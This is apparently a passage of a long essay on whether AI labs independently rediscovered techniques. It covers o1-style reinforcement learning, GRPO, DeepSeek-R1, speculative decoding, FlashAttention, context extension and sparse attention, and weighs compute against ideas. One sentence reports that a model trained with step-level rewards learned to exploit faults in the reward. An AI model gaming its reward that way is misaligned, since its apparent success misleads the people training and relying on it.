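The other way is for the model to write one long chain of reasoning, in which it can check, correct or abandon earlier steps. It can't do this across separate attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the model that caught up with o1, compares the two approaches on problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. R1 solved 62% of them using an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens, while GPT-4o solved 25% with 711 tokens. Voting among 16 GPT-4o attempts used more tokens than R1 but barely improved GPT-4o's score.

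### What was public before o1

Both of o1's graphs had public precedents. In April 2021 Andy Jones published a study of programs that play the board game Hex. He found that a program trained with ten times more compute could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the test-time compute, so each kind of compute could substitute for the other. But his programs searched through possible moves, and he had no equivalent search method for problems stated in words.

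In March 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, the self-taught reasoner. STaR had a model write out its reasoning for many questions, fine-tuned it only on the reasoning that led to right answers, and repeated the process. When the model got a question wrong, STaR gave it the answer and prompted it for reasoning that would lead there. A 6-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.5% on a test of common sense, about the same as a fine-tuned GPT-3 thirty times its size. STaR was already a simple form of reinforcement learning on chains of thought, though the chains were short.

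Two papers on test-time compute came out within a week of each other in 2024. On 31 July, Bradley Brown and colleagues reported that an open model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults in one attempt, and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. On 6 August, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that the best way to use test-time compute depends on how hard the problem is. On problems that a small model could sometimes solve, extra test-time compute let it beat a model 14 times larger. The papers share no authors and were probably independent, although both teams included researchers at Google DeepMind.

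Most of what the second graph showed was already public when OpenAI published it. But no one outside OpenAI had shown that large-scale reinforcement learning would make a general language model write much longer chains of thought and use them well.

### How GRPO works

DeepSeek, the company behind R1, had published its own reinforcement learning procedure in February 2024, seven months before o1. The procedure, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), appeared in a paper on DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and raised the model's score on a collection of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%.

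PPO, the usual procedure in RLHF, judges each answer against a value model's estimate. GRPO instead compares it with other answers to the same question. With a group of four, it works as follows:

1. The model writes four answers to one problem.
2. A program checks them and gives each a reward. If only the first is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean, 0.25, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43. The results, called advantages, are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58.
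4. Training makes the first answer more likely and the other three less likely, in proportion to their advantages. A limit keeps each update small. If the limit is 20%, there is no further gain once the right answer is 1.2 times as likely as before, or a wrong one 0.8 times as likely.
5. As with PPO, a penalty keeps the model close to the reference model.

If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model therefore has to be good enough to solve some of its training problems some of the time.

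GRPO needs no value model, and it needs no reward model when a simple program can check the answers. In that case, only two of PPO's four models have to be in memory, the one being trained and the reference model.

GRPO made the work cheaper, but it probably wasn't essential. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, in a test on competition mathematics, PPO with its usual settings did much worse than GRPO, but did nearly as well after careful tuning. A rival that didn't know about GRPO could have used PPO, though it would have spent more.

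### The models that followed

The table gives each model's score on the 2024 AIME for a single attempt, as its developer reported it.

| First public | Model | What the developer published about the method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview and o1 (OpenAI) | Reinforcement learning, two graphs | 44.6% and 74.4% |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | Almost nothing at launch | 52.5% |
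| 21 November 2024 | Tülu 3 (Allen Institute) | Full recipe, code and data, but short answers | Not a headline test; 87.6% on GSM8K for the 8-billion-parameter version |
| 28 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | Weights, but no recipe | 50.0% |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) | Almost nothing | 73.3% (version of 21 January) |
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot AI) | Detailed report | 77.5% |
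| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Detailed report and weights | 79.8% |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Little | 61.3% |

Tülu 3 doesn't really belong with the others, because it wasn't built to reason at length. Its training used PPO and rewarded answers that a program could verify, which raised its school mathematics scores by a few points. The paper presented the idea of learning from checkable answers, but no evidence that it could produce anything like o1.

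Claude's lower score doesn't show that Anthropic was further behind. The company said it had put less effort into competition problems and more into tasks its customers cared about. Claude reached 80% when it made many attempts and a scoring model chose among them.

### R1-Zero and Kimi k1.5

DeepSeek's most informative experiment was R1-Zero, which applied the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with no further fine-tuning. DeepSeek rewarded the model only for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning in the right place, and gave it no examples of good reasoning to imitate. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, or 86.7% with a majority vote among 64 attempts.

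The chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, because longer ones earned more reward. The word "wait", which often comes before a correction, hardly appeared at first and became common only after about 8,000 training steps. OpenAI had described the same behavior in o1.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable chains of reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct solutions and added some 200,000 examples of other tasks. It then went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on all of these examples, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

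DeepSeek had also tried two more complicated methods. One rewarded each step of the reasoning, which OpenAI had promoted in a 2023 paper. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was right, and the model learned to exploit faults in the reward. The other was the kind of tree search that DeepMind had used for Go, but text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves.

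Moonshot's report on Kimi k1.5 describes much the same method. Training also starts with a small set of long reasoning chains and rewards final answers, without using tree search, rewards for individual steps or a value model. The learning formula differs from GRPO, but it also compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. Moonshot put more emphasis on very long contexts and added a penalty for unnecessary length.

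The two reports came out on the same day, so neither team can have copied the other's. But both teams knew that o1 worked and had access to the GRPO paper, and Moonshot could also read the chains of thought that DeepSeek's preview had displayed since November. The teams probably worked out the missing method separately from each other. Even if neither had leaks or o1's outputs to draw on, however, they did not discover it independently of OpenAI, which had already told them that such a method existed.

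### Three lags from the announcement

The first rival preview came 69 days after OpenAI's announcement, when DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview. It beat o1-preview on AIME, and anyone could try it. (Moonshot had announced a mathematics model, k0-math, four days earlier.)

R1 matched o1 on the AIME after a lag of 130 days. It scored 79.8% on the 2024 contest, against the 79.2% that OpenAI reported for its December version of o1, a difference of less than a fifth of one problem out of 30. On the 2025 contest, which took place after R1's release, R1 averaged 11.3 problems out of 15 and o1 averaged 12.0. R1 also scored lower on difficult science questions, with 71.5% against o1's 75.7%. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* describes an early consensus that R1 was mostly less capable than o1. OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, o3, in December.

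A published recipe also took 130 days to appear. The January reports were detailed enough for other groups to start work, but they left out a lot. A peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper appeared in *Nature* on 17 September 2025, a year and five days after OpenAI's announcement. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed it, told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". The *Nature* version gives the kinds and numbers of training problems, the hardware and the cost.

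DeepSeek puts the computing cost of turning its base model into R1 at $294,000, including $202,000 for R1-Zero. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes a separate cost of about $6 million for the base model. The $294,000 also excludes salaries and failed experiments. Even so, a rival that already had a strong base model could easily afford the final step.

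Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) puts R1's total training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. If these figures are right, DeepSeek came close to o1 with about a tenth of the compute.

OpenAI's secrecy explains only part of the 130 days between o1-preview and R1. DeepSeek had a working method by 20 November, but it released R1's base model on 26 December and R1 itself 25 days later. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 took 278 hours on 512 chips, less than twelve days, so part of the time after 20 November probably went into finishing a better base model. Secrecy therefore delayed DeepSeek's first working version by ten weeks at most. The delay may have been shorter, because DeepSeek would have needed some of those weeks even with full instructions.

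### How long had OpenAI had the idea?

OpenAI had been working on reasoning long before it announced o1. On 22 November 2023 Reuters reported that some staff believed a project called Q* might be a breakthrough. Reuters' sources said the system could solve school-level mathematics problems. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project was now called Strawberry, and one of its sources compared the method to STaR. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast with three of o1's developers, identifies Strawberry as o1.

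| Start of the lag | To DeepSeek's preview | To R1 and Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First report of Q*, 22 November 2023 | 12 months | 14 months |
| Announcement of o1, 12 September 2024 | 69 days | 130 days |
| Release of the full o1, 5 December 2024 | Already out | 46 days |

Fourteen months is a rough estimate of the lag. OpenAI must have made its discovery before Reuters heard of it, which would make the lag longer. The lag could also be shorter, because a system that could do school mathematics may have been a long way from o1, and the link between Q* and Strawberry depends on anonymous sources. If the decisive step was discovering that long chains of thought keep improving with more reinforcement learning, it may have come well into 2024, but no public source dates it.

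Rivals may also have matched o1 sooner than their release dates suggest. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher quoted by Second Thoughts, thought in early 2025 that almost every leading laboratory had an internal model as good as o1.

### Why did nobody else do it sooner?

R1's method is simple and its final training was cheap, yet no other company released a similar model before o1. Second Thoughts calls this puzzling and suggests a combination of causes.

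Rivals could match o1 partly because their base models were good enough. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on general models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but these made no meaningful progress on AIME and repeated themselves as their answers got longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that several companies could now produce models like o1 because they had strong base models and the reinforcement learning stage was still small.

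But base models can't explain the whole delay. DeepSeek also ran its training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, the month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. So by then a small public model was enough to show that the method worked, though not to match o1.

Most laboratories probably lacked a reason to bet on this method over many others. Hendrycks thought that OpenAI's demonstration "did most of the heavy lifting", because it led companies to form teams to replicate o1. He estimated that replication would take a few months once a team had the idea. Rumours about Q* had circulated for ten months before the announcement, but no rival had released a comparable model. The announcement was more useful than the rumours because it gave scores, attributed them to reinforcement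 learning and showed that performance kept improving with more compute.

DeepSeek might have developed R1 even if OpenAI had never announced o1. It had been using reinforcement learning on mathematics since at least February 2024, and its next base model was strong enough for the method to work. Second Thoughts guesses that serious work on R1 began only after the o1 announcement, but the R1 preview appeared so soon afterward that an earlier start seems at least as likely. If DeepSeek was already trying longer chains of thought in the summer of 2024, keeping o1 secret would have delayed it by only a few months, though the delay could have been much longer if o1 was what persuaded it to try them.

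## Which techniques for cheaper training and serving were found twice?

Models like o1 and R1 write thousands of tokens before they answer, so the cost of each token matters more than it did for earlier models. Speculative decoding, position interpolation and trainable sparse attention all make long answers or long inputs cheaper. Two groups came up with each of these techniques within about nine weeks of each other. Several groups also found parts of a memory-saving form of attention, but only one group made it fast.

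### Drafting with a small model

A language model has to read all its weights from memory for every token it writes. As Leviathan, Kalman and Matias explain in *Looking back at speculative decoding* (2024), a modern chip can do hundreds of operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but a Transformer generating text needs only a few for each byte. Checking five tokens in one pass therefore takes hardly longer than writing one.

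Speculative decoding uses this spare capacity. A small draft model writes a few tokens, and the large target model then computes its own probabilities for all of them in a single pass. If the draft model gave a token probability *q* and the target model gives it *p*, the program works from left to right as follows:

1. It accepts the token with probability min(1, *p*/*q*).
2. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, *p* − *q*).
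3. If it accepts the whole draft, it takes one more token from the target model, which has already computed the probabilities for it.

Suppose the target model would write "cat" or "dog" with equal probability, but the draft model writes "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" 20%. The program accepts every drafted "dog", and accepts a drafted "cat" with probability 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. Accepted drafts of "cat" make up 50% of the output. The program replaces the rejected ones, another 30%, with "dog", the only word to which the draft model gave too little probability. "Dog" therefore makes up 20% + 30% = 50% of the output.

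In general, a token is proposed and accepted with probability min(*p*, *q*), and chosen as a replacement with probability *p* − min(*p*, *q*). These add up to *p*, so the output has exactly the same distribution as the target model's own output.

If the program accepts each drafted token with probability *α*, independently of the others, a draft of *k* tokens yields on average

1 + *α* + *α*² + … + *α*ᵏ = (1 − *α*ᵏ⁺¹)/(1 − *α*)

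tokens per pass of the target model. With *α* = 0.8 and four drafted tokens, this is 3.36. The gain in speed is smaller because drafting takes time. If each draft step takes 5% as long as a pass of the target model, the gain is 3.36/1.2, or 2.8 times. The target model also does about 49% more arithmetic per token, since it checks some tokens that the program then throws away.

### Two papers from one owner

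Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) published this rule at Google in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*. Nine weeks later, Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) published the same rule at DeepMind in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*.

| | Google | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| First public version | 30 November 2022 | 2 February 2023 |
| Target model | T5-XXL, 11 billion parameters | Chinchilla, 70 billion |
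| Draft model | An existing one with 77 million | One with 4 billion, trained for the purpose |
| Reported speed-up | 2.3 to 3.4 times | 1.9 to 2.5 times |

Chen and colleagues write that they worked "concurrently and independently" and that the core idea is the same. Leviathan and colleagues also call DeepMind's version independent. The nine weeks between the papers might have been enough to copy the rule and train a small draft model, so the evidence for independence is mostly the two groups' own statements, which agree.

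Alphabet owned both laboratories, though they were separate organisations until April 2023. The two papers are therefore weaker evidence about rivals than papers from competing companies would be. Staff could have talked more freely, and Alphabet could have held back both papers if it had wanted to keep the method secret.

The general idea of drafting and checking was already public. In *Blockwise Parallel Decoding for Deep Autoregressive Models* (2018), Mitchell Stern, Noam Shazeer and Jakob Uszkoreit added extra outputs to a model so it could guess several tokens at once and then check them. Their method kept a guess only if it matched the model's top choice, so it didn't work for text sampled at random from the model's probabilities. Both Alphabet papers cite the 2018 paper, so this is another multiple with a shared source.

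Xia, Ge and colleagues, at Peking University and Microsoft, came closer in *Speculative Decoding* (2022), which they first posted in March 2022 as "Generalized Aggressive Decoding". They used a separate draft model and reported speed-ups of around five times on translation. In a footnote, they claim priority for the new name, which they had used in a conference submission that became public in September, two months before Google's paper. But their program accepts a drafted token if it is among the target model's top few candidates and scores nearly as well as the best one, so the output can differ from what the target model would produce alone. If Alphabet had kept its rule secret, outsiders would still have had most of the speed, but not the guarantee of unchanged output.

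The guarantee also makes the method easy to hide, because a customer can't tell from a model's answers whether the company uses it. Google says it uses speculative decoding in AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results. Some researchers have since gone back to trading exactness for speed. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) explains that exact checking is approaching its theoretical limits, so newer methods relax the acceptance rule.

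### Attention without the full table of scores

The straightforward way to compute attention is to fill a table with the score of every token against every other. For 16,384 tokens, the table holds 268 million scores and takes up about a gigabyte of memory. A layer runs multiple attention calculations in parallel, and each needs its own table.

Softmax seems to require storing all these scores, because it divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The exponential of a score above about 89 is too large for the usual number formats, so programs find the largest score and subtract it from every score before adding up the exponentials.

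Milakov and Gimelshein (2018), in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*, showed at Nvidia that a program can find the maximum and the sum in one pass. It keeps the largest score so far and a running sum. When a larger score arrives, it multiplies the old sum by exp(old maximum − new maximum) and carries on. The same correction works for attention's weighted sum of values:

| Score | Value | Largest so far | Sum of exponentials | Weighted sum of values |
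|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 1.368 | 17.36 |
| 3 | 30 | 3 | 1.503 | 36.39 |

Dividing the last two numbers gives 24.21, the same result as ordinary attention, and the program can discard each score after using it.

Milakov and Gimelshein did not apply the running sum to attention. It made softmax alone up to 1.3 times faster, and made softmax merged with a search for the few largest results up to 5 times faster than running the two steps separately. More than three and a half years later, Rabe and Staats (2021), at Google, published the version for attention in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory*. For 16,384 tokens, it reduced the extra memory from a gigabyte to 17 megabytes. Rabe and Staats thought that the research community had overlooked the trick. They don't cite the Nvidia paper, and they learned only after posting their first draft that Hanhwi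 Jang and colleagues had published the delayed division in 2019. Jang's group had used it to move less data between chips and didn't discuss how much memory it could save.

### What FlashAttention added

Rabe and Staats's program used less memory than standard attention, but at 16,384 tokens it ran about 13% slower during inference and 35% slower when calculating gradients. In May 2022, *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reduced both the memory and the time that attention needs.

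They treated moving data as the main bottleneck. An Nvidia A100 chip has at least 40 gigabytes of main memory, which it can read at up to 2 terabytes per second. Each of its processors also has a 192-kilobyte store next to it, and together these stores run at about 19 terabytes per second. FlashAttention loads a block of queries, keys and values into the fast store, does all the attention steps there, and writes back only the output and a few running totals. During training it recalculates the scores when it needs them for the gradient, because this is quicker than fetching them from main memory.

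| GPT-2 medium, 1,024 tokens | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Data moved to and from main memory | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

FlashAttention thus does 13% more arithmetic but takes less than a fifth of the time. Its speed probably explains why so many developers adopted it. Rabe and Staats's method mainly helped people who had run out of memory, whereas FlashAttention gave everyone with a suitable chip a faster model with the same outputs, and its code was public. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) credits the FlashAttention family with making exact attention about as fast as approximate methods. Rabe and Staats partly explain why they missed this gain, saying that they worked on Google's own chips, where standard attention already made balanced use of arithmetic and memory.

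FlashAttention wasn't an independent discovery of the memory saving, since Dao and colleagues cite both earlier papers and use part of an appendix to explain how theirs differs from Google's. Milakov and Gimelshein had suggested the next step in 2018, writing that merging softmax with the calculation before it would avoid a memory access but would be harder. Nobody published a fast version for attention until four years later, although the suggestion was public and Nvidia sold the chips.

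### Squeezing a long text into a short window

Models also perform poorly on texts longer than those they were trained on. Many open models record word order with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position, so the attention score between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Meta trained LLaMA, released in February 2023, on passages of up to 2,048 tokens. Longer texts contain distances that did not occur in training, and the model's predictions become much less accurate.

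To extend a model trained on *L* tokens to *L*′ tokens, position interpolation replaces each position *m* with *mL*/*L*′. Going from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens divides every position by four, so token 8,000 gets position 2,000 and neighbouring tokens are a quarter of a step apart. The model wasn't trained on these fractional positions, but they lie between positions it was trained on, and it adapts with a little fine-tuning. *YaRN* (2023) puts this at a few billion tokens, several orders of magnitude fewer than pre-training takes.

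In June 2023 a hobbyist known as kaiokendev described positional interpolation in a blog post about SuperHOT, his fine-tuned LLaMA, whose context window he had extended from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. On 27 June a team at Meta published *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023). The team listed his post under concurrent work and explained that they had heard of it just before releasing the paper. The two discoveries were probably independent, because Meta's experiments included models with 65 billion parameters and texts of up to 32,768 tokens, which the team could hardly have added in the short time since the post. EleutherAI, an open research group, credits both on its blog.

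Meta also gave a mathematical reason why stretching is safer than running past the end of the trained range, but people didn't need the theory to get a longer window. Keeping the paper secret would have gained Meta nothing, because kaiokendev had already published a working change that took only a few lines of code. Within days another hobbyist, bloc97, posted an improved version, and he later co-wrote *YaRN*.

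### Sparse attention at DeepSeek and Moonshot

FlashAttention still calculates every attention score, so doubling the text quadruples the work. Sparse attention calculates only some of the scores. Researchers had often applied it to models already trained with full attention, which could make them less accurate. In February 2025 two Chinese companies published versions that a model could use during training: DeepSeek's Native Sparse Attention (NSA) and Moonshot's Mixture of Block Attention (MoBA).

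| | NSA | MoBA |
|---|---|---|
| First public version | 16 February 2025 | 18 February 2025 |
| How it rates a block of tokens | By a learned summary of the block | By the average of the block's keys |
| What each token attends to | The summaries, 16 chosen blocks of 64 tokens and the latest 512 tokens | A few chosen blocks and its own block |
| New parameters | Yes | None |
| Speed-up over full attention | At 64,000 tokens: 9 times forwards, 6 times for gradients | 6.5 times when reading a million tokens |

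DeepSeek also gives a speed-up of 11.6 times for generating text, but calculated it from memory traffic. For a text of 65,536 tokens, NSA reads 4,096 summaries, 1,024 chosen tokens and 512 recent ones, or 5,632 items in all, and 65,536/5,632 is 11.6. Moonshot's headline figure is 16 times, at ten million tokens. The companies used different text lengths and models, so their figures don't show which method is faster. MoBA is easier to add to an existing model, because it adds no parameters to train and the model can switch back to full attention. In Moonshot's long-text tests, the model used MoBA to process the prompt and full attention to generate the answer.

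Neither company could have built its system in the two days between the papers, and Moonshot reported that MoBA was already handling long requests to its chatbot, Kimi. Both teams could draw on earlier work such as Quest, a 2024 method that chooses blocks for a model that has already been trained. Both had the idea of training the model with block selection in place. Moonshot may have rushed to publish after seeing DeepSeek's paper, in which case the discoveries were further apart in time than the papers.

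DeepSeek used a different design in its V3.2-Exp model in September 2025. A small indexer scores every earlier token, and the model attends to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens instead of blocks. DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half at the same time. Zhipu, another Chinese company, adopted the design for GLM-5 in February 2026, so the design spread through open publication. Moonshot went back to full attention for Kimi K2, its main model of 2025, which suggests MoBA had not given the company a decisive advantage.

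### Are engineering methods easier to find twice?

There is good reason to expect developers to find these techniques independently. Clancy's condition for multiple discovery was that people can see an idea's importance in advance, and every developer can see when a chip runs out of memory or how much it costs to serve customers. These problems are also specific enough to guide the search. Someone who knows that a chip spends most of its time reading weights has a much better idea of where to look than someone who wants a model to reason better.

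The intervals between discoveries in these cases don't show a clear difference, however. The speculative decoding papers appeared nine weeks apart, about the same as the seven weeks between the attention papers of 2014, and three groups found flow matching within a month. Nobody has counted the efficiency methods that only one group found, so the rate of duplicate discovery is unknown. Two of the engineering ideas, the running softmax and drafting and checking, were public from 2018 but stayed unused for years, although the problems they solved were plain to anyone who looked at how chips' time was used.

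The time at which a limit becomes a practical problem seems to matter more. Few people needed to serve a model with tens of billions of parameters in 2018, but several companies did in 2022. Hobbyists had no reason to extend LLaMA's context window before they had the model. When a shortage is new and widespread, several people are likely to find a method that relieves it soon, so a company gains little by hiding one. A company could keep its lead longer if the method also takes rare skill to build. FlashAttention required programming a chip's memory directly, which few machine learning researchers could do, whereas kaiokendev needed only an existing model and a change to how it counted positions.

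## Do compute and data explain why ideas appear at the same time?

Players got GPT-3 to work through sums step by step within about two months of its announcement. Four months after Meta released LLaMA, a hobbyist and a team at Meta both found the same way to lengthen its context window. In each case people made the discovery soon after they first had a model to try it on.

The ripeness hypothesis extends this pattern to AI research. On this view, an idea becomes ripe when chips, datasets or base models become good enough to show that it works. Groups that buy the same chips and download the same data reach that point at about the same time, so their discoveries cluster.

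If this is right, discoveries should be rare before the threshold and common soon after it, and they should come closest together among groups with similar budgets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the compute for notable AI models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If two groups' compute grows at that rate and one has twice as much as the other, the smaller group reaches any given level about six months later (log 2/log 4.1 = 0.49 years). With a tenfold difference, the lag is about 20 months.

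An idea that anyone could have tested on hardware from five or ten years earlier would count against the hypothesis that compute and data explain simultaneous discovery. So would an idea that only one group had long after others had the means to find it. But someone who already knows when an idea was discovered can easily choose a compute or data threshold that fits the hypothesis, so a fair test has to establish when the scarce resource became available without relying on the date of the discovery.

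### Image recognition on graphics chips

The best evidence for ripeness comes from image recognition between 2010 and 2012. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over a picture, and backpropagation, which calculates the gradient layer by layer, had both existed since the 1980s. Dan Cireşan, Schmidhuber and two colleagues in Switzerland ran backpropagation on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), they called backpropagation an "ancient algorithm" and suggested that progress in hardware might matter more than in algorithms. Their GPUs trained networks more than 40 times faster than standard processors.

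The error rate on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, fell to 0.35%. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) noted in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* that nobody else had substantially improved the record for seven years. By February 2012 the group had reached 0.23%, close to human accuracy, and its networks made half as many mistakes as people on photographs of traffic signs. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) estimated that a fast processor of 2011 was more than 60,000 times faster than one of 1991, and that careful GPU code gave a further speedup of 50 to 100 times.

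That September a Toronto network, later called AlexNet, won the ImageNet contest. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, reports that training took five to six days on two GPUs. Based on the Swiss group's speed-up factors, the same training would have taken one and a half to three years on a single ordinary processor, and at least 90,000 years on a 1991 machine. The Toronto group also needed the contest's 1.2 million labelled pictures. They expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

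The dates fit the hypothesis well. The contest began in 2010, Nvidia launched that model of GPU that November, and AlexNet followed within two years. But this is not a clear case of independent discovery, because Krizhevsky and colleagues cite the Swiss work and compare their way of splitting a network across two GPUs with it. Both groups used the same model of GPU, but the Swiss papers of those years report results on smaller image collections, not on the decisive dataset.

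The results also became impressive only gradually, as researchers kept trying while the chips improved, so there was no sharp threshold. *Machine Learning FAQ* lists convolutional networks that other groups had run on GPUs in 2006, 2009 and 2010, mostly with inflexible code.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) offers a general explanation for such delays. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits existing chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker dates the invention of backpropagation to 1963 and its reinventions to 1976 and 1988, but deep networks became widely accepted only three decades after most of their parts were in place. Processors at the time fetched data through one narrow channel, which suited logic programs but not the large matrix multiplications in a neural network.

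The three inventions of backpropagation show that people can have an idea repeatedly without the hardware that makes it valuable. The inventors lacked convincing evidence that it would work on hard problems. Spending money alone was not an efficient way to get that evidence. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

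Shared chips may also lead groups to the same ideas. Hooker describes capsule networks, a neural network design for images that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. Researchers with the usual hardware have little reason to pursue such a design. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about Transformers, which suit current chips, and diffusion models for text. Other groups are therefore most likely to discover a laboratory's secret independently if it suits the chips everyone owns. Hooker admits, though, that it is hard to know whether a neglected idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

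### How much do the gains depend on scale?

If an idea helps only in large training runs, a group with little compute may try it and reject it. Gundlach and colleagues measured how often this might happen. They define a new method's gain as the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach the same loss. An earlier study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

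They first removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time, and found that most raised compute efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, came to 21.7-fold, but making all the changes at once gave only a 7.9-fold gain. They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and compared how fast each improved with compute. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high loss, and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. A Transformer without the changes made after 2017 improved with scale at nearly the same rate as a modern one.

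At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of only about 20 times. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, it is 3,360 times:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer sized by OpenAI's 2020 rule | 352 times |
| DeepMind's split between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes make up 88% of the total. The figures for 2023 are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, about 1/6,000 as many as GPT-3. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference in scaling between LSTMs and Transformers by 25%.

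They conclude that limits on compute may make important ideas harder to discover as well as harder to use. This is plausible, and some methods might do worse than their rivals until the training run is large. But the Transformer is a poor example, because a gain of about eight times is easy to notice in a small experiment.

Drawing on this work, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a more sceptical account in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He guesses that, apart from the well-tuned Transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 amount to less than a factor of ten. He points out that if researchers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only scale, the measured gain over LSTMs would have kept growing every year. Much of the apparent progress would then involve no new idea that anyone could hide or rediscover.

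Data may explain more than compute. Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data.

Byrnes says he is not an expert and has never trained a language model, and several readers disagreed with him. One listed many recent methods that Gundlach and colleagues, whose study stops in 2023, hadn't tested. The same reader noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute, although its paper described no algorithm that would obviously explain this. Byrnes replied that Gopher had 20 times as much book text to draw on. If he is right, the later groups lacked a collection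 of books, and having the same idea would not have given them one.

### What published innovations cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, counted the compute behind individual ideas. He listed 36 innovations that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, and added up the training runs in the paper that introduced each one. He also recorded the speed of the hardware in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second. An H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, provides about 1,000. Some of his entries are:

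| Innovation | First public version | Total FLOP | Hardware, TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| ZeRO (splits the weights, gradients and optimizer's records across chips) | October 2019 | Negligible | 50,000 |
| Memory-efficient attention | December 2021 | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ | 123 |
| DeepMind's scaling law | March 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | Not available |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
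| Multi-head latent attention (DeepSeek's memory-saving design) | May 2024 | 1.56 × 10²³ | Not available |

A group limited to GPT-2's training compute could have developed about half of the 36 ideas, and a group with only eight H100s could also have developed about half. The two limits exclude different ideas. ZeRO, for example, needed hardly any arithmetic, but its developers needed the equivalent of 50 H100s to test it.

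Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so finding an idea and confirming that it worked took more compute than his totals show. But researchers with less compute might have managed with smaller experiments. He also couldn't include methods that companies keep unpublished, which may require more compute.

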